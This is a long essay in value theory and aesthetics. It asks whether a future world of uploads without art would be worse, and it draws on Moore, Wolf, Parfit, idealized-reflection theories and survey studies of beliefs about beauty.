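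Moore's test is hard to carry out properly. We have to picture the two worlds to compare them, and the filth may disgust us, so our preference may depend on our own reaction even though the test assumes that nobody sees either world. The test also makes it easy to confuse the claim that something is beautiful with the claim that its beauty has value. To use Louise Hanson's example, an aesthetic realist thinks that Venice would be beautiful even if nobody enjoyed it. Someone could agree and still think that the beauty of an unseen Venice has no value.

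Later in the same book, in *Chapter VI*, Moore himself called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he implicitly abandoned even this small value in his *Ethics* of 1912, because he now held that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness. This brought him close to Sidgwick, though he never accepted Sidgwick's view that pleasure is the only good. If both were right about consciousness, the beauty of the mountains in a world without art would do little to make up for the loss of everyone who admired them.

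### What Moore thought we would lose

The artless world has lost the enjoyment of beautiful things, which Moore thought was one of the two greatest goods by far, though it has kept the other, personal affection.

Moore thought that appreciating beauty requires both an awareness of a thing's beautiful qualities and a fitting emotion towards them. A man might hear every note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony without noticing how the notes form melodies and harmonies. Another might feel the right emotion without being aware of any notes. Moore thought that neither state had much value. The upload who analyses a sonata and feels nothing has the awareness but lacks the emotion.

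Moore called a combination like this an "organic unity", whose value can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He applied the same idea to admiration and the thing admired. He gave no figures, but suppose that admiring something beautiful is worth 10 by itself, that the beautiful thing's existence is worth 0.1, and that the combination adds another 5 when the thing admired really exists. The total is then 15.1. When the last admirer disappears, only 0.1 remains, even if the object is perfectly preserved.

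Moore's view is less favourable to art than it first appears. He thought it better to admire a real landscape than an equally beautiful painted one, and that the world would improve if real things of equal beauty replaced the best representational art. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also saw no separate worth in creating beauty. On his view, the main loss in the artless world is the taste for beauty, so a people who made no pictures but loved their mountains might have lost little that he cared about.

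His view also oddly implies that uploads who live among virtual mountains have a more valuable experience if they know the mountains are virtual. They are then like someone enjoying a painting, which Moore considered a great good. He thought that a false belief like taking the mountains to be real makes the whole experience worse.

### Does art have to be good for us?

In *Good-for-nothings*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2010) takes a position between Moore's and the view that art matters only because it benefits people. Her main example is the seventeenth-century Dutch painter Gerrit Dou. If Dou had become a chemist instead, his customers would have bought other fine paintings, and perhaps nobody would have been worse off. Wolf still thinks the loss of his paintings would have been a great shame. She concludes that we should value Dou's paintings for their quality, and that their quality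 doesn't consist in making anyone better off.

Wolf accepts the objection that the paintings do benefit people, just as a man who saves a drowning child benefits the child even if another swimmer was about to jump in. But she argues that this benefit can't explain the paintings' value. In her view, reading George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* is good for us because it is a good novel, and a life goes better partly through contact with excellent things. She admits she can't yet say what makes beauty good, if not its benefit to us.

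But Wolf agrees with Sidgwick that art is worthless if no one could appreciate it. She wouldn't bother to save a great painting locked in a vault that would destroy itself if anyone tampered with it. She thinks that if humanity had already perished, the destruction of the Louvre would give us nothing further to regret.

So for Wolf, the worth of the archive in the artless world depends on whether anyone could still come to appreciate it. If a few months of listening could revive the inhabitants' feeling for music, the recordings would still have value, like good books that nobody has read yet. But they would be as worthless as the painting in the vault if the inhabitants had permanently lost the capacity for that feeling and no other audience would ever come.

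### Art as a source of pleasure

Aesthetic hedonism is the view that beautiful things are valuable because they give pleasure to those who experience them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the aesthetic (revised August 2026) describes it as the prevailing view, though opposition has grown over the past decade or so.

Monroe Beardsley defined a thing's aesthetic value by its capacity to please people who experience it "correctly and completely". That condition allows for a reader to overrate a novel by misunderstanding it. Without it, no work could be overrated, because nobody can get more pleasure from a thing than it is able to give. Harrowing works, such as Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, are also difficult for a definition based on pleasure. Some hedonists say we take pleasure in our own horror or despair at such a work. Others say these experiences can be worth having even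 without pleasure.

If aesthetic hedonism is true, the artless world lacks certain pleasures. Aesthetic hedonism is only a theory of aesthetic value, so it doesn't settle how much that lack matters. A pure hedonist holds that pleasure is the only good of any kind. An average life in a world with art might contain 60 units of pleasure from work and friends and 20 from music, stories and scenery. If an average life in the artless world contains 85 units from work and friends alone, a pure hedonist has to call it the better life.

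Critics object that if art matters for the experience it gives, a drug that gave the same experience would be just as good. Hedonists usually reply that nothing else could give the same experience, because an experience of a symphony is partly defined by the symphony. Even if they're right, this doesn't help a pure hedonist who wants to save symphonies, because on her view a quite different experience with more pleasure would be better.

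Another problem for hedonism, which Wolf raises, is that most people seem to enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* more than *Middlemarch*, yet *Middlemarch* is the better novel. A hedonist can answer that only the pleasure of well-informed readers counts. But those readers presumably enjoy *Middlemarch* more because they notice its structure, its prose and its insight into people. In that case the novel's quality explains their pleasure, which is the reverse of the hedonist's explanation.

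The philosopher James Shelley adds that a reader who overrates a thriller gets extra pleasure from her mistake. If pleasure were all she wanted from books, she would have a reason to stay mistaken. Yet people generally want to see a work as it is. Hedonists have begun to answer these objections, and the dispute is still open. If the critics are right, people in the artless world are missing more than a source of pleasure, because they fail to notice something good about the works in their archive.

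### Art as something people do

In *Being for Beauty* (2018), the philosopher Dominic Lopes develops the most detailed alternative to hedonism. He points out that people do much more with beauty than contemplate it. They hang posters, plan gardens, choose books for a reading group, match wines with dishes and restore old video games. Hedonism makes the audience's pleasure central, but Lopes thinks none of these activities is more central than the others.

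Lopes calls his account the network theory, because each activity belongs to a social practice in which people have different roles and skills. On this account, a gardener has reason to plan a garden well because anyone has reason to do well whatever they are doing. What counts as doing well, and which skills it takes, depend on the practice and the person's role in it. Lopes also argues that some pleasures come only to people who aren't seeking them. A visitor to the Louvre who looks at Chardin's paintings for enjoyment may not enjoy them.

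The network theory explains well why art matters to people who are already involved in it, but it explains less well why a world without art would be worse. People in that world have no gardens to plan, so they aren't failing to plan them well. The theory derives aesthetic reasons from a general reason to act well, and these people still act on that general reason when they work together skilfully in engineering and medicine. If the end of art is a greater loss than the end of jousting, we need something besides this theory to explain why.

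C. Thi Nguyen and Matt Strohl think encounters with art are valuable more for the looking, interpreting, pondering and arguing than for reaching the right verdict. Nick Riggle thinks things have aesthetic value if engaging with them promotes a community in which people help one another develop their individuality and exercise a special kind of freedom. Shelley and several others argue that aesthetic value is basic, so we can't explain it by pleasure, achievement or community. They think a beautiful thing deserves a certain experience, and that part of this experience is seeing that the thing deserves it.

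| Where the value lies | What the artless world lacks | Could something else take its place? |
|---|---|---|
| In beautiful things, seen or unseen | Little, as long as the mountains and the archive remain | Only other beautiful things |
| In appreciating beauty, as Moore mainly held | One of the two greatest goods | No, though other goods might outweigh it |
| In pleasure, if pleasure is the only good | Nothing, if its inhabitants have as much pleasure | Yes, any equal amount of pleasure |
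| In acting well within shared practices | Many skills and roles | Probably, if other practices are as demanding |
| In interpreting and discussing works | A kind of open-ended attention | Partly, through puzzles or research |
| In a community that fosters individuality | One way of building such a community | Yes, if another practice did it as well |
| In a basic value of its own | Any experience of that value | No |

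### Could other goods take the place of art?

Derek Parfit considered an extreme form of replacement in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986). He imagined choosing between a hundred years of extremely high quality, which he called the "Century of Ecstasy", and an endless life that was always barely worth living, which he called the "Drab Eternity". The only good things in the Drab Eternity were muzak and potatoes.

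If each day of the Century of Ecstasy were worth a thousand days of the Drab Eternity, then 100,000 years of the Drab Eternity would be worth as much as the whole Century of Ecstasy, and any longer stretch would be worth more. Parfit denied that such sums settle which life is better. He thought the Century of Ecstasy would be better for him than any amount of muzak and potatoes.

Parfit then applied a similar idea to the whole world. He imagined a series of changes, each of which benefits people on balance. The world loses Mozart's music in the first change, Haydn's in the next, and later Venice and Verona, until only muzak and potatoes remain. Parfit suggested that we might reject the first change, because losing one of the best things in life can make the world worse even if people gain more than they lose. He called this view perfectionism.

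Parfit saw a serious difficulty with perfectionism. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. It is hard to believe that no amount of Haydn could make up for losing Mozart. But if enough of the slightly worse music always makes up for losing the better, it follows by small steps that enough muzak could make up for losing Mozart. Parfit admitted that perfectionism sometimes seemed "crazy" to him, but he saw no other way to avoid the conclusion that enough muzak and potatoes would be best.

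A world without art could still have some of the best things in life. Parfit counts the best relationships among these, along with the best creative activity and aesthetic experience, and an artless world could have wonderful friendships. It might also have the excitement of scientific discovery. Parfit's argument gives us a reason not to exchange art for a greater quantity of mild contentment, but much less reason to refuse to exchange it for something else that is among the best things in life.

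A pluralist, who thinks there are several basic kinds of good, can still say such an exchange involves a loss. Suppose a young woman has to choose between becoming a cellist and a biologist, and rightly chooses biology. She may still regret giving up music, because biology doesn't offer what music would have given her. If pleasure were the only good and biology gave her more of it, her regret would make no more sense than regretting the swap of a ten-pound note for a twenty.

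Pluralists needn't put art above everything. Moore thought pain a very great evil, and Parfit rejected the idea that preserving the best things always matters more than preventing great suffering. If the world without art were also free of agony, both might have considered it better than ours overall, while still regretting the loss of art.

Elegant mathematics, by contrast, may itself be beautiful rather than a replacement for beauty. In the eighteenth century, Francis Hutcheson took it for granted that theorems could be objects of taste. Drummond and Earley's *Editors' Introduction* describes an article in which the philosopher Panos Paris argues that beauty in the ordinary sense needn't be sensuous or easy. One of his examples is the proof of Euler's identity, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, which connects five of the most important numbers in mathematics.

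So if the uploads loved elegant proofs, their world wouldn't be artless in the sense described, because they would see beauty in mathematics. To test this, we could give them two correct proofs of a theorem, one short and illuminating and the other a check of a thousand cases. If they kept returning to the short one even when it saved them no work, they would probably be admiring it.

Mathematics could replace only part of what art gives us. Paris distinguishes beauty from aesthetic success, and many successful works aren't beautiful in the ordinary sense. Titian's *Flaying of Marsyas* is harrowing, and other works are comic or absurd. A proof can be elegant or surprising, but nobody can mourn a father through one, as Felipa Japegi does in her song by recalling the sound of his axe.

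### Art that we couldn't follow

Some changes that look like the end of art might only put it beyond our understanding. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom asks readers to imagine gradually improving their own minds. At first they notice layers in music that they had never heard. By their 170th birthday they have invented new art forms, and they listen to music that is "to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". An ordinary human listener might hear only noise. Alexander's hopeful story about our successors includes art of this kind.

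We would need some reason to call it art, though. By the definition used so far, its makers would have to create it largely for the experience of it, through whatever senses they have. Putting great effort into something complicated and useless to us wouldn't be enough, because that could also describe a display of wasted energy or the record of a financial market. Someone would also have to have the experience, so patterns exchanged by unconscious machines would not be art, however intricate they were.

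We could look for signs of such experience without understanding the works. These minds might return to a work after they have extracted all its information, argue about which works are better and change one another's minds with reasons, or keep works that no longer impress anyone. None of these signs is conclusive, since a mind could do all this to gain status, but together they would make it more likely that the works were art.

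Our own reactions would be much less reliable. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in 1970 that what we perceive in a work depends on what kind of thing we take it to be. He imagined a type of art called "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but moulded to stick out from the wall like maps of different terrains. Picasso's painting looks violent and dynamic to us, but someone who took it for a guernica would notice mainly how flat it was, and might find it cold and lifeless.

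Walton thought that this person would be wrong about the painting, because Picasso meant it as a painting and his society already had that category. We could make the same mistake about our descendants' art. David Hume advised critics to put themselves in the position of the audience the artist made the work for. We can often do this with art from another century by learning some history, but that wouldn't help us with a work that required hearing a thousand melodies at once.

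On most of these views, our inability to appreciate such a work wouldn't make it less valuable. A hedonist would count its audience's pleasure, and Wolf requires only that some competent audience could exist. Dogs can't follow Beethoven's late quartets, but that doesn't make the quartets worse. Still, we would get nothing from the new art, and we would find it hard to tell whether our descendants had better art than ours or had just come to like something trivial.

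Bostrom's gradual story makes this easier to judge, because each stage of the improving mind can enjoy what the previous stage enjoyed. At 170 it presumably still remembers what Mozart was like, so it can compare the old music with the new. But a series of small steps could also lead downwards, as in Parfit's example, and every generation might be content with what remained. Minds that could no longer enjoy Mozart couldn't tell from their own experience whether the steps had led up or down. Even if their own music was far better, nobody would be able to enjoy Mozart's any more, and Wolf might call that a great shame for the same reason she would regret Dou's becoming a chemist.

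## Would people who had thought it through still want art kept?

Minds that can't enjoy Mozart are poor judges of what they have lost, just as we are poor judges of music we can't follow. If they and we rely on present taste, we will probably each prefer our own world. Taste also often depends on ignorance, as when someone finds Indian classical music shapeless because she has never learned what the players are doing. Many philosophers therefore ask what people would want under idealized reflection, if they knew the facts and had thought clearly for long enough.

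Charles Darwin came closer than most people to judging art both with a taste for it and without one. He believed that human music began in courtship, so he had one explanation of where his taste came from. He wrote in his autobiography that poetry, pictures and music had delighted him when he was young, but that he had since almost lost his taste for them. He thought he had lost some happiness, not that he had outgrown a mating display, and if he could live again he would make a rule of hearing some music every week. Unlike descendants who had never felt the earlier pleasure, though, he could remember it.

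### Better judges and better-informed selves

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume looked for a rule that could reconcile people's different feelings about art, and found it in the joint verdict of "true judges", critics with good sense, delicate perception, long practice, wide experience comparing works, and no prejudice. To explain delicate perception he borrowed a story from *Don Quixote*, which *Readings in the History of Æsthetics* reprints. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

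People who have spent decades comparing paintings can tell us which ones are good. They are less suited to deciding whether the world needs paintings, because they wouldn't have spent that time if they didn't already care about them.

Several later philosophers replaced the expert with an improved version of the person whose values are in question. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed testing whether each of a person's desires survives exposure to the facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want water.

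On Railton's account, a person's improved self advises the real person but doesn't have to share their situation. A mind that knew every possible melody might find music dull because nothing in it could be a surprise, but it could still want ordinary people to go on listening.

David Lewis suggested in 1989 that something is a value if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. This fits the case of Darwin, who had lost most of his desire for poetry but wished he still had it. Lewis left open whether everyone would respond in the same way.

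In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity and proposed it as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on those wishes where they agreed. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should treat him as wanting box B.

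### A music lover learns where her love came from

Suppose Nadia loves piano music and learns that this kind of love began as part of courtship among her distant ancestors. The evidence for that theory is weak, but let us assume it is true.

Brandt called his test "cognitive psychotherapy". In the definition Sennett quotes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nadia might picture her ancestors' courtship whenever a nocturne begins, for months. Nobody may praise or scold her, reward her, use their prestige or put her in a relaxed mood, because any of these could change her desire without giving her relevant information. By this test, her love of music would be irrational if it couldn't survive the process.

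What happens to Nadia's love of music depends on what she thought she loved. Brandt described four common ways desires go wrong, and a love of music could go wrong in any of them.

A person's love of music may rest on a false belief. Nadia may think, as some ancient philosophers did, that musical harmony follows the same laws as the movements of the planets, and that her pleasure in a chord is a glimpse of those laws. If she loves music for this reason, learning that the pleasure evolved for courtship should weaken her love.

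Another is a desire that comes from other people's influence. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. Nadia might likewise discover that she goes to recitals mainly to be seen.

People also generalise from unusual cases. Nadia might have heard her first string quartet on the happiest evening of her life and expected the same joy from quartets ever since. Finally, early deprivation can exaggerate a desire. A child from a home without music might grow up to buy more records than she could ever play.

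In the last three cases, the fact that undermines the desire is about Nadia's own life. Her ancestors' courtship matters only in the first case, and only because she had believed a different story about where her pleasure came from. But if she loves the way a pianist's left hand holds back the beat, she learns nothing new about the playing by learning about courtship. The left hand will still hold back the beat the next time she listens, so I expect she will still love it.

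That expectation is a guess about psychology, and Brandt's definition depends on how a particular person would actually respond. Someone else might find nocturnes faintly ridiculous after months of picturing our ancestors courting. Brandt would have to call that person's love of music irrational, even though it involved no mistake. He tried to keep the test realistic by counting a liking as irrational only so far as repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that this is still a claim about an imagined situation. Hardly anyone will do the months of reflection, so we can usually only guess at the result.

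The test can also be too lenient. Brandt accepted that some likings are learned so firmly in childhood that no facts could remove them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett points out that an alcoholic's craving could then be rational too, if it persists when he knows exactly what drink is doing to him. A love of music might pass the test just because it is hard to remove.

Sennett suggests dividing desires into three groups instead of two: irrational desires, which facts weaken; rational desires, which facts create or strengthen; and desires that facts leave unchanged. Nadia's love might belong to more than one group. Learning the story about courtship would probably leave it unchanged, but learning how a fugue works often makes people enjoy fugues more. Being strengthened by facts is better evidence for her love than merely surviving them.

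Even so, Brandt's test gives the inhabitants of the world without art no reason to take up music. When he called a desire rational, he meant only that having it isn't irrational, and he said that lacking it needn't be irrational either.

### Why keep desires that evolution gave us?

Yudkowsky defended evolved values in a series of blog posts. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he asks why natural selection produced people who don't spend their lives trying to copy their genes. He explains that early brains couldn't work out that eating fat in autumn would help them have offspring the following summer, so selection gave them a taste for fat, along with separate desires for status, play, learning and much else. Humans later became able to plan, and they used that ability to satisfy those desires. They now enjoy chocolate, sex with contraception and recordings of Bach, whether or not these lead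 to more children.

Yudkowsky finds a life devoted to reproduction unattractive partly because we also evolved tastes for novelty, complexity and elegance. He admits that these tastes come from evolution, like our other desires, but doesn't think that is a reason to dismiss them.

He gives a fuller answer in *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), which is mostly a dialogue. One speaker is amazed that so ugly a process as evolution produced creatures who can admire a flower. The other replies that this looks like a coincidence only to someone who imagines beauty as a standard outside human minds. Bach's Little Fugue in G minor may be beautiful, but the only measure of its beauty is in human brains. The first speaker then tries to defend beauty from first principles by saying that it leads us to create new things instead of repeating old ones, but this would persuade only someone who already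 preferred novelty.

A sceptic who tells Nadia to give up music must also appeal to something else she cares about, and, as Kahane points out, evolution shaped our other values too. This argument won't satisfy an aesthetic realist, who believes in a standard outside human minds.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that a future which doesn't inherit human values in detail will contain almost nothing worthwhile. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but never gets bored. It might find the best experience and replay it for ever. Another mind might want the feeling of discovery but not care whether it had discovered anything. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them.

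These examples make a good case that losing one value can ruin a future that keeps the rest. But Yudkowsky says that only some losses would do this, and he doesn't show that losing art is one of them. The uploads in the artless world are conscious, fond of one another and still making discoveries, so they have kept most of what he wants to protect. Perhaps a mind couldn't lose its love of music without losing its taste for novelty, in which case losing art would be much more dangerous. Nobody knows whether human values depend on one another in this way, which is a good reason to be careful about removing any of them.

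### Thoughtful people who would let art go

Long reflection and wide experience of art don't always make people want to keep the art they know. Leo Tolstoy knew art well and said he had worked on the question of its value for fifteen years. In *What Is Art?* (1898), he condemned most of the admired art of his time, including Beethoven's Ninth Symphony and nearly all his own fiction. He thought it would be better to have no art at all than to keep art that corrupted people, though he would still have kept simple songs and stories that unite people in good feelings.

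A pure hedonist might even think the artless world is better than ours, because its inhabitants have slightly more pleasure. Suppose she has played the cello for thirty years and knows what music is like. She may miss it terribly and still think that her loss matters less than everyone else's gain. To change her mind, we would have to change her view of what is good, and more facts about music might not do that.

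Other people would let art go because they think our descendants should live by their own values. Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of seeking too much control over the values that will shape the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. We would probably resent it, for example, if twelfth-century monks had made everyone prefer plainsong to all other music for ever, even if they had acted sincerely and after long thought.

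Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in *Value is Fragile*. He says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. But only some humans value that kind of variety, and he thinks such a galaxy is very unlikely unless minds that want it work to create it. If we leave the outcome to chance, he expects something more like a universe full of paperclips.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would accept whatever comes next, but a weaker one to someone who would defer only to descendants who are conscious, kind and thoughtful. That person should care how those descendants came to live without art. If they knew art well and decided against it, respecting their values means accepting the decision. But if each generation gave up a little more art to keep up with its rivals, perhaps nobody ever judged it worthless. That possibility gives even a deferential person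 a reason to support keeping the capacity for art in new minds.

### Why should an ideal judge's verdict matter to me?

In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson raised what he called the real problem with Hume's standard. If the true judges all prefer Bach to the pop songs I love, and Bach bores me, why should I care what the judges like?

Levinson answers that people in many periods and cultures have admired some of the same works, which is evidence that those works can give people unusually rewarding experiences. Critics who fully appreciate those works, and can tell them from lesser ones, are likely to be good guides to other works that could reward us. If we want better experiences, we have a reason to follow these critics' advice.

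But this is a reason only for someone who could have those experiences. An upload who feels nothing when she hears Bach gains nothing from the advice, unless she can become able to enjoy him. Levinson's argument doesn't show that she should, especially if she would have to give up something else she enjoys.

Theories that appeal to a better-informed self avoid part of this problem, because the advice comes from a version of the same person. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could be informed in the way these theories require. To compare two lives, a judge has to know what each is like for the person living it. Sobel pointed out that some lives depend on not knowing about the alternatives. A judge who remembers Mozart can't have the experience of an upload who has never heard of him. We could erase the judge's memory before each life and restore all the memories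 at the end, but it is doubtful that such a mind could compare the lives well.

Rosati added that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A shy person and a bold one would learn different things from living the same life. A judge able to appreciate every possible life would have to be very unlike Nadia, so she might wonder why that judge's preferences should decide what is good for her.

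This difficulty is especially serious for art. An upload can't know what it is like to love a sonata unless somebody gives her the capacity to love one, and once she has it, she may well want to keep it. She could equally suggest that Nadia switch off her own pleasure in music for a year and see how little she misses it. Each would learn something but also be changed by the experiment, and it would be hard to tell whether her verdict came from what she had learned or from how she had changed.

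### Reflection that ends in different places

Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how she reflected. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether an ideal process of reflection would include reading the book. The paper also describes machines that give their users intense bliss, after which they come to think that time in the machine is the highest good.

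If Nadia spent a month in such a machine, she might decide that music had only been a feeble substitute for it. She could have learned how good bliss is, or she could have developed something like an addiction. An aesthetic realist could at least say that one of her two verdicts on music, from before and after the machine, is closer to the truth. We can't say that if her values are simply whatever she would want after ideal reflection, because we don't yet know which process counts as ideal. Asking her afterwards wouldn't help, because she would also be glad of the change if the machine had successfully brainwashed her.

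Carlsmith then imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something humans have no concept of. Galaxy Joe can compare it only to happiness and abstract jazz, and he thinks the closest short answer to whether it's conscious is no. The actual Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead. Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith can't tell whether to believe him. Many of us would be in the same position if our descendants told us they had replaced art with something better.

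Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had already partly addressed such cases. He used "spread" for how unpredictable the result of someone's reflection is, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain that result to the person now. When both are large, he thought, the AI should be slow to act on a positive wish but quick to heed a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have, though it may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake.

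The same rule would protect music even if people who had thought it through reached mixed conclusions, because the capacity to enjoy music is so hard to recover once lost. But the rule doesn't determine how much music anyone should make, or how much competing minds should sacrifice to keep that capacity.

Another problem is that people differ. Yudkowsky wouldn't settle their differences by majority vote, and thought that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. This could help devoted art lovers if most other people were indifferent, but it could equally help a small group of committed hedonists. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers both agreement and compromise as routes to a good future. A compromise over art looks fairly easy in principle, because art lovers and hedonists could divide the resources and each create the kind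 of world they prefer. It would fail if the hedonists thought that every concert wasted resources that could have produced more pleasure, and refused to allow any.

The disagreement may also have limits. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. If he is right, eating bricks would be a mistake for him even though those selves disagree about much else. Similarly, few plausible ways of reflecting would lead Nadia to want silence for its own sake. More of them might lead her to prefer something else to music, and there may be no consensus on that choice.

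Carlsmith concludes that we should treat our idealized selves as advisers. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he writes, and he thinks people partly create their values by choosing. On this view, Nadia can consider what her wiser selves would say and then commit to keeping music alive, without first having to find out that they would all agree with her. But someone who commits to a future without music isn't necessarily making a mistake either. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked out this view.

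### What people now believe about taste

Nobody can carry out these ideal reflections, but researchers have asked ordinary people what they think about judgments of taste. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) found that people considered ethical statements almost as objective as scientific facts, and clearly more objective than statements about social conventions or taste.

The largest study, *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019), asked 2,392 people in 19 countries across the Americas, Europe and Asia specifically about beauty. Each person described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said that one of the two was correct and the other was not. Another 41% said both were correct, and 52% said neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness here.

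The 41% were close to a view that Hume described but didn't accept as the whole truth. Liberty Fund's *David Hume on the Perception of Beauty* quotes his statement of the view that a thousand different feelings about the same object are all correct, because no feeling represents what is really in the object.

The share who thought one side was correct ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia, but it was the least popular answer in every region. East Asians most often said both were correct, while South Americans most often said neither was.

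The wording may have exaggerated the result, since two people can both be right about what each *finds* beautiful. Cova and colleagues checked this with smaller groups recruited online.

| Disagreement | Share who said that only one side was correct |
|---|---|
| Whether each person finds a thing beautiful (main study) | 7% |
| Whether each person finds a painting beautiful | 13% |
| Whether a painting is beautiful | 23% |
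| Whether a distant tower is round | 70% |

Better wording therefore raised the figure, but it stayed well below a majority. The method has another weakness. Nearly everyone should have said that only one side was correct about the tower's shape, yet 30% did not. David Moss and Lance Bush argued in 2021 that such surveys are hard to interpret, because people may not understand the answers as the researchers intend.

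The questions also left out comparisons between works of very unequal quality, like Budd's between Bach and a few tones thrown together. People might have answered those differently. Hume, for example, wrote that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife.

After allowing for age, country and other differences, Cova and colleagues found that better-educated people were less likely to say that only one side was correct. So were people who did better on three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, such as one about the price of a bat and a ball. The odds fell by about 23% with each additional correct answer. If more reflection led people towards aesthetic realism, we might have expected the opposite.

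But these measures are crude, because someone can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle without ever having thought about beauty. The pattern was different among people who had thought about it professionally. In an earlier survey of philosophers, 41% said that aesthetic value is objective and 34.5% that it is subjective. Among specialists in aesthetics, 26% chose "subjective", compared with 46% of other philosophers. The specialists may have understood something that others miss, or people who already believed in objective beauty may have been more likely to specialise in aesthetics.

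None of these answers shows whether people want art to continue, since someone who thinks beauty is entirely a matter of opinion may still give her savings to an orchestra. A more relevant study would teach people the theories of how art evolved, give them months with music they had previously dismissed, and then ask what they would sacrifice so that art could continue after their deaths. But the participants would have grown up with music, so their answers would be weak evidence about what an upload without any feeling for it would decide.
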